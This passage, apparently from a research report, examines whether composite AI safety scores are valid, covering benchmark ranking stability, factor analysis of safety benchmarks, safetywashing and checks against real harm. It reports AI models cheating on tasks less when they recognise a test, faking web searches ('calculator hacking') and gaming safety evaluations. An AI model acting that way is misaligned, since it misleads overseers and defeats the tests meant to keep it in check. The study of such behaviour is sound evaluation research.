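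They also examined seven benchmarks that average scores. They replaced some of the correct answers in each task with random ones, which shrinks the gaps between models on that task but should keep their order. In both groups, more diverse benchmarks were less stable. The correlation between diversity and the share of model pairs that changed order was 0.96 for averaged scores and 0.61 for combined rankings. Up to 54% of pairs could be reversed on the Open LLM Leaderboard, which has a diversity of 0.82, compared with 11% on GLUE, a set of similar language tasks with a diversity of 0.16.

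These are worst cases that an algorithm searched for, and some of the changes are less trivial than Zhang and Hardt suggest. Randomising 99% of a task's answers has nearly the same effect as cutting its weight by 99%, and few people would expect a ranking to stay the same after that. But the trade-off is still a problem for safety scores. A builder combines refusals, truthfulness and agent conduct because they differ, and the more they differ, the more the ranking depends on the builder's choices. A very stable score may have several axes that measure much the same thing.

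Gordienko and colleagues are more optimistic, because real tests don't produce every possible set of votes. For example, majority voting among an odd number of measures always gives a consistent ranking if the models can be lined up, such as from small to large, so that each measure ranks one model highest and the others lower the further they are from it on either side. In their HELM data, votes by three measures of accuracy were consistent every time. When one measure of accuracy voted alongside speed and shortness, 81% of the rankings were consistent. Safety scores are probably closer to the second case, since models that refuse more harmful requests often answer fewer harmless ones.

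When the votes form a cycle, they recommend looking for a model that beats every other one. If there is none, they recommend publishing the smallest group of models that each beat every model outside the group. They tried this on 80 datasets from OpenML, a public collection of machine-learning tests. Forty gave a full ranking and another 21 had a clear winner. Eighteen of the remaining 19 produced a shortlist, from which users can choose according to what matters most in their application.

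## Testing whether the axes measure one thing

A composite gives a stable ranking when its axes rank AI systems similarly, but it matters why they agree. Scores for refusals, truthfulness and safe conduct as an agent might rise and fall together because one disposition in the model produces all three, because larger models do better on most tests, or because the same kind of software graded the answers. Researchers can check these explanations against recorded answers, using methods that psychologists developed for intelligence and personality tests.

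### What makes a score valid

The psychologists Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl set out the idea of construct validity in 1955, for attributes that nobody can observe directly and that have no agreed standard to check a test against. They proposed stating a theory of how the attribute relates to other things, then seeing whether the test scores fit it. For instance, people should score higher on an anxiety test before an exam than on holiday.

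In 1959, Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske added two checks that were more specific. Tests of the same attribute should agree (convergent validity), and they should agree less with tests of other attributes (discriminant validity). Campbell and Fiske also advised measuring each attribute by several methods, since two questionnaires may agree only because both are questionnaires.

In 1989, Samuel Messick treated validity as a single overall judgment of how well evidence and theory support the conclusions and decisions people base on scores. Michael Kane holds that people can validate only a particular interpretation and use of a test's scores, not the test itself. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, apply Kane's view to AI agents by asking whether a developer could swap one safety benchmark for another when choosing a model.

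In 2004, Denny Borsboom and two co-authors proposed a stricter definition of validity, which *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (Stewart, Botter and colleagues, 2026) adopts for AI. Under this definition, a test is valid only if the attribute it is meant to measure exists and differences in that attribute cause differences in the results. Kane's view allows a score that mixes unrelated behaviours to be valid for a stated purpose, such as shortlisting chatbots. Under Borsboom's definition, such a score can measure safety only if models have a single property that drives their answers on every axis.

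Builders of AI benchmarks often do little of this work. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences. About 78% of the papers defined what they were measuring, but nearly half of those definitions were contested, as with "harmlessness". Just over half offered evidence of construct validity, and only 16% used error estimates or statistical tests to compare results. About 61% treated their subject as a composite, and Bean and colleagues advise measuring the components separately in such cases. These figures are approximate because reviewers who coded the same paper agreed only moderately.

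### Factor analysis and item response theory

Factor analysis starts with the correlations between axes and looks for a smaller number of unobserved factors that could produce them. With one factor and standardised results, the model is:

Result on an axis = loading × factor + error

An axis's loading is its correlation with the factor. If one factor explains everything the axes share, the correlation between any two axes is the product of their loadings. For example, if three refusal tests have loadings of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, their correlations should be 0.72, 0.63 and 0.56. The factor explains 81%, 64% and 49% of the variance in the three tests (the squares of the loadings), or 65% on average.

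Suppose a truthfulness test has a correlation of 0.45 with the first refusal test. Under a one-factor model, its loading must be 0.5, so its correlations with the other two should be 0.40 and 0.35. If those correlations are close to zero, one factor cannot account for the results, and the researcher tries two.

Item response theory (IRT) works with individual test items. In the two-parameter version, the probability that a model passes an item is:

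P = σ(a(θ − b)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

θ is the model's ability, b is the item's difficulty, and a is the item's discrimination, meaning how sharply it separates models with ability just above b from those just below. In a safety test, "ability" may just be a tendency to refuse. The table shows the chance that each of three models refuses each of three invented harmful requests.

| Model's θ | Blatant request (a = 2, b = −1) | Disguised request (a = 2, b = 1) | Badly worded request (a = 0.5, b = 1) |
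|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88% | 12% | 38% |
| 1 | 98% | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 99.8% | 88% | 62% |

The blatant request barely separates the two stronger models, while the disguised one separates them well. The badly worded request is as difficult as the disguised one but separates the models much less well. When researchers estimate θ from a set of answers, they weight each passed item by its discrimination. The disguised request therefore counts four times as much as the badly worded one, whereas a plain pass rate would count them equally.

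IRT therefore estimates its item weights from data, but it assumes that a single trait, θ, underlies all the answers. The trait it measures is whichever one best separates the models, which may not be the one the builder meant to measure.

### Eight safety benchmarks

The largest such study of safety tests is *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, by Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026). They gave up to 192 language models 5,255 items from eight benchmarks covering harmful requests, harmless requests that look harmful, and truthfulness. They used IRT to estimate each model's ability on each benchmark, then ran a factor analysis on the 134 models with complete results.

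A one-factor model explained 47% of the variance in these abilities and fitted badly. Its RMSEA, which measures how much the predicted correlations differ from the actual ones, was 0.32, and researchers usually want less than 0.06. Two factors explained 69% of the variance and three explained 77%. On the CFI, another common measure of fit with a usual minimum of 0.95, the three-factor model scored 0.97 and the two-factor model scored 0.88.

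| Factor, as named in the study | Benchmarks | Who or what grades the answers |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal strictness | HarmBench, SORRY-Bench, AHB and, in reverse, OR-Bench-Hard | Language models |
| Truthfulness | TruthfulQA, Do-Not-Answer | A text-similarity model and a classifier |
| Contextual harm | AdvBench, Health-ORSC | Software that matches set phrases |

Refusal strictness was almost uncorrelated with truthfulness (0.01) but had a correlation of 0.65 with contextual harm. The evidence for a third factor is weaker than for a second. Some criteria favoured two factors, and no solution reached a close fit by RMSEA. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues treat only the presence of at least two factors as a firm result.

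The factors' names may also be misleading. Do-Not-Answer and AdvBench both test whether models refuse harmful requests, yet neither belongs to the refusal factor. Grading method could also explain the grouping, since the three factors coincide with the three kinds of grading in the table's last column. Campbell and Fiske's approach would require grading each behaviour in several ways before naming the factors.

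OR-Bench-Hard rewards models for answering harmless requests. Its correlations with HarmBench and SORRY-Bench were between −0.67 and −0.77, so models that refused more harmful requests usually refused more harmless ones too. HarmBench and SORRY-Bench had a correlation of 0.89 with each other. An average of the three scores therefore counts a model's tendency to refuse twice in its favor and once against it.

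When Fonseca Rivera and colleagues reversed the OR-Bench-Hard scores so that all three benchmarks pointed the same way, the average correlation among them rose from −0.18 to 0.78. A 25-item test then reproduced the composite's ranking of models with a correlation of 0.96, up from 0.79.

The reversed composite is a much cleaner measure of how readily a model refuses, but a worse safety score, because it rewards refusing harmless requests. A builder who wants to avoid both refusing harmless requests and answering harmful ones may have good reason to keep an axis that makes the composite less statistically coherent. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues recommend reporting each ability separately and justifying the weights in any total.

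The fitted model also supports a person-fit check, which measures how surprising an AI system's answers are given its estimated ability. A system that fails easy items while passing hard ones fits poorly even if its pass rate is normal. In human exams, such patterns can indicate cheating or careless answering.

To test the check, Fonseca Rivera and colleagues told models that they were under evaluation and should be as cautious as possible. When this instruction applied only to one category of harm or only after a trigger phrase, the check flagged at least 90% of runs, but it also flagged 10% of ordinary models. It caught only 35% of runs in which the model was more cautious throughout, because such a model looks like an ordinary strict one. Comparing the model with its own earlier results caught 84% of those runs. The experiments used instructions, so they do not show whether the check would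 catch a model trained to evade it.

### Inside a single benchmark

Factor analysis of benchmark totals assumes that each total is meaningful. Stewart and colleagues tested this assumption for HELM Safety, Stanford's suite of five benchmarks, by looking for a single tendency to refuse harmful requests that four of its datasets might measure. Three of the four are saturated, with average pass rates between 0.92 and 0.94 across 81 models. Only HarmBench, with a pass rate of 0.67, still separates the models well enough for item-level analysis.

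HarmBench contains direct harmful requests, requests set in a longer scenario, and requests to reproduce copyrighted text. Stewart and colleagues hid a fifth of the results, fitted various IRT models to the rest, and used them to predict the hidden results. They measured accuracy by log-loss, the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability the IRT model assigned to the actual result. A lower log-loss is better. The last column converts the log-loss into a typical value of p, and the first row shows the result of always predicting the overall pass rate.

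| Prediction based on | Log-loss | Typical probability given to the actual result |
|---|---|---|
| Overall pass rate | 0.63 | 53% |
| Best model with one dimension | 0.322 | 72% |
| Three dimensions, one per kind of request | 0.258 | 77% |
| Seven dimensions, one per category of harm | 0.255 | 77% |

A statistical model with three dimensions outperformed one with a single dimension in all five random splits of the data, so HarmBench's total score does not measure a single tendency. Copyright was the clearest outlier. It correlated at 0.45 with the direct dimension and 0.60 with the scenario-based dimension, while those two correlated at 0.79 with each other. Stewart and colleagues point out that reproducing a copyrighted text depends mostly on whether an AI model memorised it, which has little to do with recognising a dangerous request.

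The evidence for two distinct attributes is much weaker without the copyright items. Separating direct from scenario-based requests still improved prediction every time, but only from 0.293 to 0.278, or about one percentage point of typical probability. Someone who wants a rough measure of refusal could reasonably drop the copyright items and average the rest. Stewart and colleagues say this result alone does not establish that there are two attributes.

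Stewart and colleagues also tested whether the company that made a model affected its answers. If every answer depends on one overall tendency to refuse, an OpenAI model and an Anthropic model with the same tendency should be equally likely to pass any given item. The researchers sorted models into three bands by estimated ability and compared the two companies' pass rates within each band. On 13 of the 398 items, the difference was too large to attribute to chance. When they matched models separately on direct, scenario-based and copyright requests, only one such item remained.

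One explanation is that companies can reach the same total with different strengths. If one company's models refuse more copyright requests and the other's refuse more direct ones, their totals can match while their results on individual items differ. But the second analysis estimated ability from the same narrow group of items it was testing, so the ability estimate could have absorbed real differences between the companies. Stewart and colleagues do not claim to have ruled these out.

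The comparison involved only 21 OpenAI models and 11 Anthropic models, many of them closely related. The full pool of 81 models includes three versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo, and Claude Opus 4 both with and without extended reasoning. Stewart and colleagues warn that counting such closely related models as independent may exaggerate the differences between developers.

Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, doubts that AI models form a "population" in the statistical sense. Companies may release only models that did well in their own tests, and new models quickly replace old ones. A factor structure found in one year's models may therefore not hold for the next year's.

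Small pools of models also make the estimates unstable. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues split their models into two halves and picked the 25 AdvBench items with the highest discrimination in one half. In the other half, the discrimination of these items was only 28% as high. Adding statistical assumptions that limit extreme estimates raised this to 68%.

### Safety tests that track capability

A common factor could also be general capability. Ren, Basart and colleagues tested this on 26 chat models in *Safetywashing* (2024). They used principal component analysis to combine 12 tests of knowledge and reasoning into a capability score, then correlated that score with each safety benchmark. In the table, a higher benchmark score always means safer behaviour.

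| Benchmark | What earns a high score | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral norms | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people would prefer | 0.79 |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating demographic groups alike | 0.33 |
| Human-written jailbreaks | Resisting prompts designed to defeat safeguards | −0.31 |
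| Sycophancy | Not simply repeating the user's view | −0.67 |
| WMDP, biology | Lacking knowledge relevant to biological weapons | −0.88 |

The capability tests correlated with one another at about 0.68 on average, so ETHICS and TruthfulQA followed general capability as closely as a typical capability test did. Ren and colleagues concluded that around half of safety benchmarks had this problem. They used the term "safetywashing" for presenting an ordinary gain in capability as progress on safety. The danger for a composite is that several axes with different names may all give higher scores to the same larger model.

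The way a benchmark scores answers could matter as much as its subject. Ren and colleagues compared two measures of whether a model's confidence matches its accuracy. The Brier score had a correlation of 0.96 with accuracy itself, because its formula also rewards correct answers, while the other measure had a correlation of only 0.20.

A safety test that correlates highly with capability adds little to a capability score when comparing the models studied. The test may still measure safety, since more capable models might really be more truthful, and a buyer would want to know that. A test with a strong negative correlation also adds little. Ren and colleagues regard the WMDP tests as unlikely to be used for safetywashing, since more capable models do worse on them, but a buyer who already knew the models' capability could have predicted most of the ranking.

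A dominant factor can also result from the scale used for the scores. Kearns analysed language models' scores on 19 reasoning tasks and found that one factor accounted for 72% of the tasks' shared variation. This factor tended to rise with model size. When Kearns converted the scores to a scale that stretches differences near 0% and 100%, the largest factor's share fell to 41%. The share was the same whether or not the analysis took model size into account, so the change of scale seems to have caused the drop. Anyone who reports that one factor explains most of the results should therefore check whether this still holds on another reasonable scale.

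Later studies have only partly confirmed the 2024 finding. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks. Tests of ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour correlated more strongly with capability tests than with other tests of their own kind. Refusal and over-refusal tests measured something clearly distinct. As in the study of eight benchmarks, models that did better on refusal tests usually did worse on over-refusal tests. The main results were similar for models released before and after October 2024.

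Desai and colleagues also found that benchmarks with the same label often disagree. Some pairs of refusal tests and some pairs of bias tests had correlations near or below zero. A shared grading format predicted similar rankings about twice as strongly as a shared subject did. When they sorted grading into just two groups, by a language model or by any other method, a shared subject no longer predicted similar rankings. This makes it more likely that grading also shaped the three factors in the study of eight benchmarks.

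BBQ, a widely used bias test, shows how a safety test can end up measuring capability. In one item, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model has to answer who is strong. The right answer is that nobody can tell. A model may answer "John" because of a stereotype or because it reasons badly, and BBQ's accuracy score doesn't distinguish between the two. Models' rankings on this score were closer to their rankings on reasoning tests than to their rankings on other bias tests.

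Wang and colleagues found similar problems in tests of agents. Of the 18 models that completed three such tests, Llama 3.1 8B got the safest score on AgentHarm, which measures how much of a harmful task an agent completes. But it resisted only about a third of attempts to hijack it with planted instructions, and when it reviewed records of other agents' work, it labelled only 4% of the harmless ones as harmless. AgentHarm counts a failed attempt at a harmful task as safe, so a weak model may score well partly because it can't complete the tasks.

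The link with capability again depended on the scoring rule. On the test in which models review agents' records, scores had a correlation of 0.71 with general knowledge under a rule that counts both missed unsafe records and harmless records marked unsafe. The correlation was 0.16 when the score was the share of harmless records correctly identified. Under the test's official rule, a program that always answered "unsafe" would have beaten five of the 21 models.

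Wang and colleagues found one case of convergent validity. After they adjusted for general knowledge, AgentHarm had a correlation of 0.72 with a separate jailbreak test, although the plausible range was 0.17 to 0.97. Both tests measure compliance with harmful requests, so the correlation supports reading AgentHarm as a test of compliance but isn't evidence that it measures safety in general.

An apparent trade-off between avoiding harmful tasks and recognising harmless records also disappeared as the sample grew. The correlation was −0.64 with seven models and 0.02 with 18. A quarter of random groups of seven from the same pool would have produced a correlation of at least 0.5, positive or negative. Many published comparisons of new models include no more than seven or eight.

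*Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments* (2026), which compares five harm benchmarks, calls their scores "protocol-dependent measurements rather than intrinsic properties of a model". This fits well with the evidence that changing the grading or scoring rules can move an unchanged model up or down.

### Scores that need no common factor

Someone who builds a composite safety score without claiming that safety is one attribute can accept all of this evidence. Such a score can be formative, meaning that its components jointly define what is scored, and a formative score needs no common factor. A price index, for example, combines the prices of bread, rent and petrol, and economists do not reject it when rent rises while petrol gets cheaper. Kenneth Bollen and Richard Lennox made this argument about psychological measurement in 1991. Desai and colleagues accept that it limits their own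 conclusions, and give the example of the Apgar score, which sums up a newborn's condition from five signs that need not be correlated.

This is a good defence of combining refusals, truthfulness and agent conduct. Low correlations can even help, because each axis then adds information the others lack. But the defence only works if the builder meets some other requirements.

The list of components needs its own justification. Dropping one of twenty similar items from a reflective score changes little, because the other nineteen measure the same attribute. A formative score is defined by its components, so dropping one changes what the score means, just as leaving out rent changes what a price index measures. A builder who leaves out agent conduct has defined a different kind of safety and should say so.

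Each component must also be a sound measurement. In a price index, the difference between bread and petrol does not excuse using the wrong bread prices. Components such as "refusing harmful requests" are usually meant to measure one tendency, so factor analysis and IRT still apply to them, even if they do not apply to the total. HarmBench's copyright items would be a problem in a formative score too.

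Correlations still help find duplicates. HarmBench and SORRY-Bench rank models so similarly that giving each a full share of the total would roughly double the weight on refusals. The builder could average the two scores first and treat the result as one axis.

A formative score also supports fewer conclusions. If one factor drives a model's answers, good results on the tested items are a reason to expect good results on similar untested ones. Without that factor, the total describes only the tested items.

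The hardest requirement to meet is a basis for the weights. A price index takes its weights from household spending. If rent is 30% of a typical budget and bread is 2%, a 10% rise in rent adds 3% to the index and a 10% rise in bread adds 0.2%. The closest equivalent for a safety score would be to weight each kind of failure by how often it happens in use, multiplied by how much harm it does. Logs of real conversations can help in estimating frequency. Estimates of harm have to come from people's judgments of severity or, better, from records of actual harm.

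## Testing whether a score predicts harm

A safety score has predictive validity if systems with better scores go on to do less harm. Records of harm can be used to test this, as well as to set the weights. A score can pass the test even if its builder guessed the weights. None of the AI safety scores described so far has passed it, but a composite score from medicine has, and one from road safety has come close.

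### Newborns and cars

In 1953 Virginia Apgar, an anaesthesiologist, published a score for the condition of newborn babies. Staff rate five signs (heart rate, breathing, reflexes, muscle tone and skin colour) as 0, 1 or 2 and add up the ratings. Apgar picked signs that staff could judge quickly and weighted them equally on her judgment alone, so at this stage the score was as bespoke as CORTEX or AIRA-F.

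Apgar compared her score with outcomes from the start. Her paper covered 1,025 babies, according to *The Molecular Apgar Score*, and she set the ranges for poor (0 to 2), fair (3 to 7) and good (8 to 10) condition after looking at their outcomes. *Virginia Apgar (1909-1974)*, a history of her work, says the data grew to over 15,000 deliveries. Two other doctors, Drage and Berendes, then confirmed that the score predicted infant deaths and added a second rating five minutes after birth.

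A low Apgar score still predicts newborn death. *Apgar score and neonatal mortality in China* covers more than 6.5 million births. Of the babies who scored 3 or lower at both one and five minutes, about 47 in 100 died, compared with 1 in 2,000 of those who scored 7 or higher both times.

The score does not always predict death, though. *Preterm Neonatal Mortality and Its Associated Factors in Ethiopia* pools studies of premature babies and finds that a one-minute score below 7 did not predict death, but a five-minute score below 7 did, with a risk about 1.8 times as high. Doctors have also been criticized for using the score to predict neurological problems, which needs its own evidence.

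Missing outcomes can distort the check too. One of the four hospitals in *Use and implications of the Apgar score in evaluating resuscitation of newborns* reported no deaths because it had transferred every critically ill newborn to another hospital. An AI company could likewise have no failures on record if people reported them to someone else.

The road safety example is Euro NCAP, a European programme that crash-tests new cars and summarises the results in stars. Lie and Tingvall (2002), in *How Do Euro NCAP Results Correlate with Real-Life Injury Risks?*, compared the stars with Swedish police reports from 1994 to 2000. Drivers of highly rated cars might simply have milder crashes, so they looked only at collisions between two cars and compared what happened to the two drivers:

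Relative risk = crashes that injured the rated car's driver / crashes that injured the other driver

For severe and fatal injuries, three-star cars had a relative risk of 127/208, or 0.61. Some of this advantage came from weight, since the three-star cars were on average 190 kg heavier than the two-star ones. The last column of the table removes the estimated effect of weight.

| Rating | Crashes with a severe or fatal injury | Relative risk | Relative risk without the effect of weight |
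|---|---|---|---|
| Unrated | 1,227 | 0.92 | 0.98 |
| Two stars | 226 | 0.92 | 0.89 |
| Three stars | 267 | 0.61 | 0.75 |
| Four stars | 59 | 0.65 | 0.70 |

Lie and Tingvall concluded that cars with three or four stars were about 30% safer than the rest in severe crashes. They found no clear difference for minor injuries, and they could not tell whether four-star cars were safer than three-star cars. The data included only 59 crashes for four-star cars, so the true ratio for those cars before the weight adjustment could be anywhere from about 0.47 to 0.89.

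They did not call this proof that the stars predict injuries. Manufacturers that take safety seriously may do well both in the tests and on the road, and a car built only to do well in the tests might not protect anyone in a real crash. They also said the result did not apply to individual cars.

Euro NCAP also rates how well cars protect pedestrians. In *The Correlation Between Pedestrian Injury Severity in Real-Life Crashes and Euro NCAP*, Strandroth, Rizzi and colleagues checked that rating against pedestrians' injuries. In speed zones up to 50 km/h, the average risk of lasting impairment was 17% lower for pedestrians hit by two-star cars than for those hit by one-star cars, and the risk of more serious impairment was 38% lower. Builders of AI safety scores should likewise test each axis separately against harm, because a composite can predict harm even when one of its axes does not.

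All these researchers had plenty of cases, and hospitals and police forces were already recording deaths and injuries for other purposes. *The Apgar Score and Infant Mortality* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2013) could cover over 25 million American births because the government links birth and death records. The things being scored also stayed much the same. Newborns in 1960 were much like newborns in 1953, and a car protects its driver in much the same way for years after its test. AI developers, however, replace their models within months and change the instructions and tools in between, and nobody counts the harm from these systems as completely as a registry counts deaths.

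### Likelihood, severity and exposure

Safety engineers use safety integrity levels to turn the likelihood and severity of harm into requirements. Each level limits the chance that a protective device will fail when needed. An emergency shutdown valve needs a higher level if its failure could kill people than if it could only ruin a machine. For devices that seldom have to act, the international standard IEC 61508 sets limits from 1 in 10 at level 1 to 1 in 10,000 at level 4.

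Few AI safety tests measure either the likelihood or the severity of harm. Yu and colleagues found that 79% of 210 benchmarks relied on pass-or-fail rates and only 36 distinguished degrees of severity. Of those 36, only 14 justified the distinction, for example with earlier research or an industry standard. For their own trial benchmark on teenagers' mental health, the researchers asked experts to assign numbers to four levels of urgency. The experts chose 0, 0.1, 0.4 and 1, which are far from the equal steps that most rating scales assume.

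As a formula, their method of adjusting failure rates for how often each topic comes up is:

Expected frequency = (1 − refusal rate) × prevalence

The table applies it to Claude 3 Haiku on four topics. Each topic's prevalence is its share of conversations in WildChat, a public collection of a million chatbot conversations from 2023 and 2024.

| Topic | Refusal rate | Prevalence | Unrefused requests per 1,000 conversations |
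|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 97.8% | 0.05% | 0.01 |
| Hate | 95.1% | 0.14% | 0.07 |
| Violence and extremism | 84.8% | 0.79% | 1.2 |
| Sexual content | 80.6% | 5.93% | 11.5 |

These refusal rates come from the paper's appendix. Its main table swaps the rates for violence and sexual content, and swaps the results too. With the rates printed there, the formula gives about 1.5 per 1,000 for violence and 9 for sexual content, and neither figure matches the printed results. (The 84.8% refusal rate given for sexual content at the start of the report came from the main table. With the corrected rate, unrefused requests are about 1,000 times as frequent for sexual content as for self-harm, not 800 times.)

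Accounting for exposure can reverse a ranking. Across these four topics, Claude 3 Opus refused 85.1% of harmful test requests on average and Llama 3 8B refused 82.9%. But Opus refused a smaller share than Llama on sexual content, the most common topic, so the formula gives it 20.0 unrefused requests per 1,000 conversations, compared with 13.7 for Llama. Accounting for severity can reverse the order again, making Opus safer if a failure on any of the other three topics does more than about 15 times as much harm as a failure on sexual content.

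The formula assumes that requests in real conversations are as harmful as the test prompts and as hard to recognise. This is doubtful because people often write about sex and violence for legitimate reasons, so the formula's figures are best read as order-of-magnitude estimates.

Adding severity makes the estimate more useful but much less certain. Yu and colleagues estimate a mid-sized chatbot service's yearly liability for copyright violations by multiplying 3.65 million requests, a 1% share of relevant requests, a 0.6% failure rate, a 0.2% chance of legal action and a loss of $31,591 per case. The product is about $14,000, which they round to $10,000. But the calculation requires the average court award, and $31,591 is the midpoint of awards on a logarithmic scale, which a few very large awards barely affect. If the awards follow a log-normal distribution with the spread Yu and colleagues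 report, the average is about 13 times higher and the liability is closer to $180,000.

Including exposure also turns the score into an estimate of total harm. In the mental health benchmark, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5 gave inadequate responses equally often (12.5%) in scenarios about suicide attempts. Yu and colleagues still rate GPT-5.6 Sol's potential harm about 14 times higher, mainly because they estimate that ChatGPT has 59% of this use and Claude 3%. A regulator needs the estimate of total harm to decide which product to inspect first, but a parent choosing a chatbot needs the rate of inadequate responses.

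### How much evidence a check needs

A system that has never failed a test may still fail in use. After n independent tests without a failure, the 95% upper limit on the probability of failure, which Lonkar uses in his gates, is roughly 3/n (the rule of three). The next table applies this rule to the safety integrity levels.

| Safety integrity level | Highest chance of failure allowed | Tests needed without a failure |
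|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 10 | 29 |
| 2 | 1 in 100 | 299 |
| 3 | 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 |
| 4 | 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 |

Even very large samples can miss failures that affect many conversations. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) tested OpenAI models on about 100,000 conversations, enough for a 95% chance of catching a failure that occurs in 0.003% of conversations. A service with 100 million conversations a day could have 3,000 such failures daily. A rarer failure, one that happens once in 10 million conversations, has only about a 10% chance of appearing even in a sample of 1 million.

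Showing that a score predicts harm also requires enough systems to compare. The next table gives the smallest true correlation between score and harm that a study would have an 80% chance of detecting at the usual 5% significance level.

| Independent systems | Smallest detectable correlation |
|---|---|
| 9 | 0.82 |
| 20 | 0.59 |
| 50 | 0.39 |
| 100 | 0.28 |

If the Future of Life Institute's grades for nine companies correlated at 0.6 with some later record of good conduct, the 95% confidence interval would run from −0.11 to 0.90, so the grades could predict conduct very well or not at all. Grading more companies would narrow the interval, but only a few build the most advanced models.

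A study of model scores has more cases, though fewer than the number of released models suggests. If 50 models belong to ten families and the models in each family behave almost identically, the study has about ten cases and can reliably detect only correlations of about 0.79 or more.

Each system also needs enough recorded failures. If one model fails twice as often as another while doing the same amount of work, researchers would need about 68 failures across both models to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Three incidents across two models are too few to rank them, however alarming the incidents were.

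### Forecasts checked against real use

The closest thing to a validation study is OpenAI's *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026). The researchers took real conversations with an earlier model, cut each one off after a user's message and had a new model write the next reply. They counted how often the new model misbehaved, then measured the same behaviours in real conversations after its release. They analysed about 1.3 million conversations in all. For GPT-5.4, they fixed their forecasts for 20 kinds of misbehaviour before looking at the outcomes.

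They compared this method with OpenAI's usual tests, which use prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. Among behaviours that became at least 1.5 times more or less common, the simulation correctly predicted the direction of change 92% of the time. The usual tests were right 54% of the time, barely better than chance. The comparison covers only a small number of changes, all involving forbidden content such as sexual material, but it is a poor result for a kind of test that safety scores often rely on.

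The simulation did less well against a much simpler forecast, that rates would not change. For GPT-5.4, it was more accurate than that forecast for only 11 of the 20 behaviours and had no overall advantage. When rates did change substantially, the simulation had the smaller error in 8 of 11 cases. Its worst forecast was for "calculator hacking", where a model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for something. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 conversations, and the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times the prediction.

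These outcomes also measure misbehaviour rather than the harm it causes. A version of GPT-5 classified the misbehaviour both in the simulation and after release, so any kind it tended to miss would be undercounted in both the forecast and the outcome. Even so, Williams and colleagues made forecasts that real use could prove wrong, which builders of composite safety scores have yet to do.

Agreement between two tests is weaker evidence that a score predicts harm. Sheahan and Carroll had a model read replies to ordinary WildChat messages and flag anything it judged misaligned. The resulting ranking of 11 models correlated at 0.97 with their ranking on Petri, an Anthropic tool that simulates high-stakes situations. One possible explanation is that everyday chats reveal how models act when the stakes are high. Sheahan and Carroll also suggest that Petri's total may largely reflect common faults,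 such as making things up, instead of the rare and dangerous behaviour it was built to find. Deciding between these explanations would require records of what the models later did.

### Why results may not carry over

Models can often distinguish tests from real use. Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to classify transcripts as one or the other. It labelled at least 98.9% of transcripts from each kind of ordinary test as tests, but only 5.4% of real conversations. It recognised the tests from obvious clues such as exam-style questions.

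Recognising a test matters only if it changes the model's behaviour, and there is less evidence on that. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes an experiment in which Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 could cheat on a task. It cheated 34% of the time, but only 7% of the time when the prompt included a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark. The line made little difference to its predecessor, Fable 5.1, which cheated 57% of the time without it and 53% with it. The experiment took a couple of days and used one task environment, and peralice calls the findings very tentative.

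A difference like this could rank models in the wrong order. Suppose model X cheats 30% of the time in real use but 5% when it recognises a test, and it recognises 80% of tests. Its measured rate will be 10%. Model Y cheats 15% of the time in both tests and real use. Y looks worse than X on the test but cheats half as often in real use.

Developers now acknowledge the problem in the safety documents they publish with their models. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that Claude Mythos 5 showed significant awareness of being tested and did not always put it into words. For the later Mythos 5.2, Anthropic examined the model's internal activity during safety audits and, in 43% of transcripts, linked test awareness to a choice the model made. The figure for three earlier models was between 32% and 36%. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that the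 company gives little idea of how much test awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction. Chow (2026) reports in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* that Chinese models had almost no test awareness until recently but came close to American ones within a few months.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes results from Apollo Research, an outside tester. Astra's output mentioned being tested in 41% of Apollo's samples at one reasoning setting and in 51% at the highest. Partly for this reason, Apollo said that Astra's low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about its alignment.

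OpenAI's own simulation used 54,218 real coding tasks from its staff. Astra received 34 flags for severe misbehaviour, and the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol received 73. Astra also showed awareness of being tested in 9.6% of the tasks, against 2.8% for Sol, so OpenAI repeated the comparison after removing the tasks in which either model showed this awareness. Astra still had about 57% fewer severe flags. Other developers should adopt this check, although it misses awareness that does not appear in a model's written reasoning.

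A change of setting can matter as much as a change of model. OpenAI tested four models on office tasks, such as handling email and purchases, with and without an instruction about when to ask the user for approval. The percentages are shares of tasks with a harmful or unauthorised outcome.

| Model | Without the instruction | With the instruction |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 3.4% | 3.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 13.5% | 5.7% |
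| GPT-5.6 Sol | 18.8% | 8.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 19.7% | 7.2% |

The instruction more than halved the rate for three of the models and put Luna ahead of Sol. A score from either column would mislead a customer whose setup matched the other. Users also change over time. In Williams and colleagues' data, the rate of a typical misbehaviour varied more while one model was in service than it did between that model and the next.

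A score can also lose its value because people rely on it. Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. This can happen without deliberate cheating. Suppose a developer trains twenty versions of a model and releases the one with the best safety score. If half of the variation in their scores comes from quirks of the test, about half of that version's lead over the average will disappear in use.

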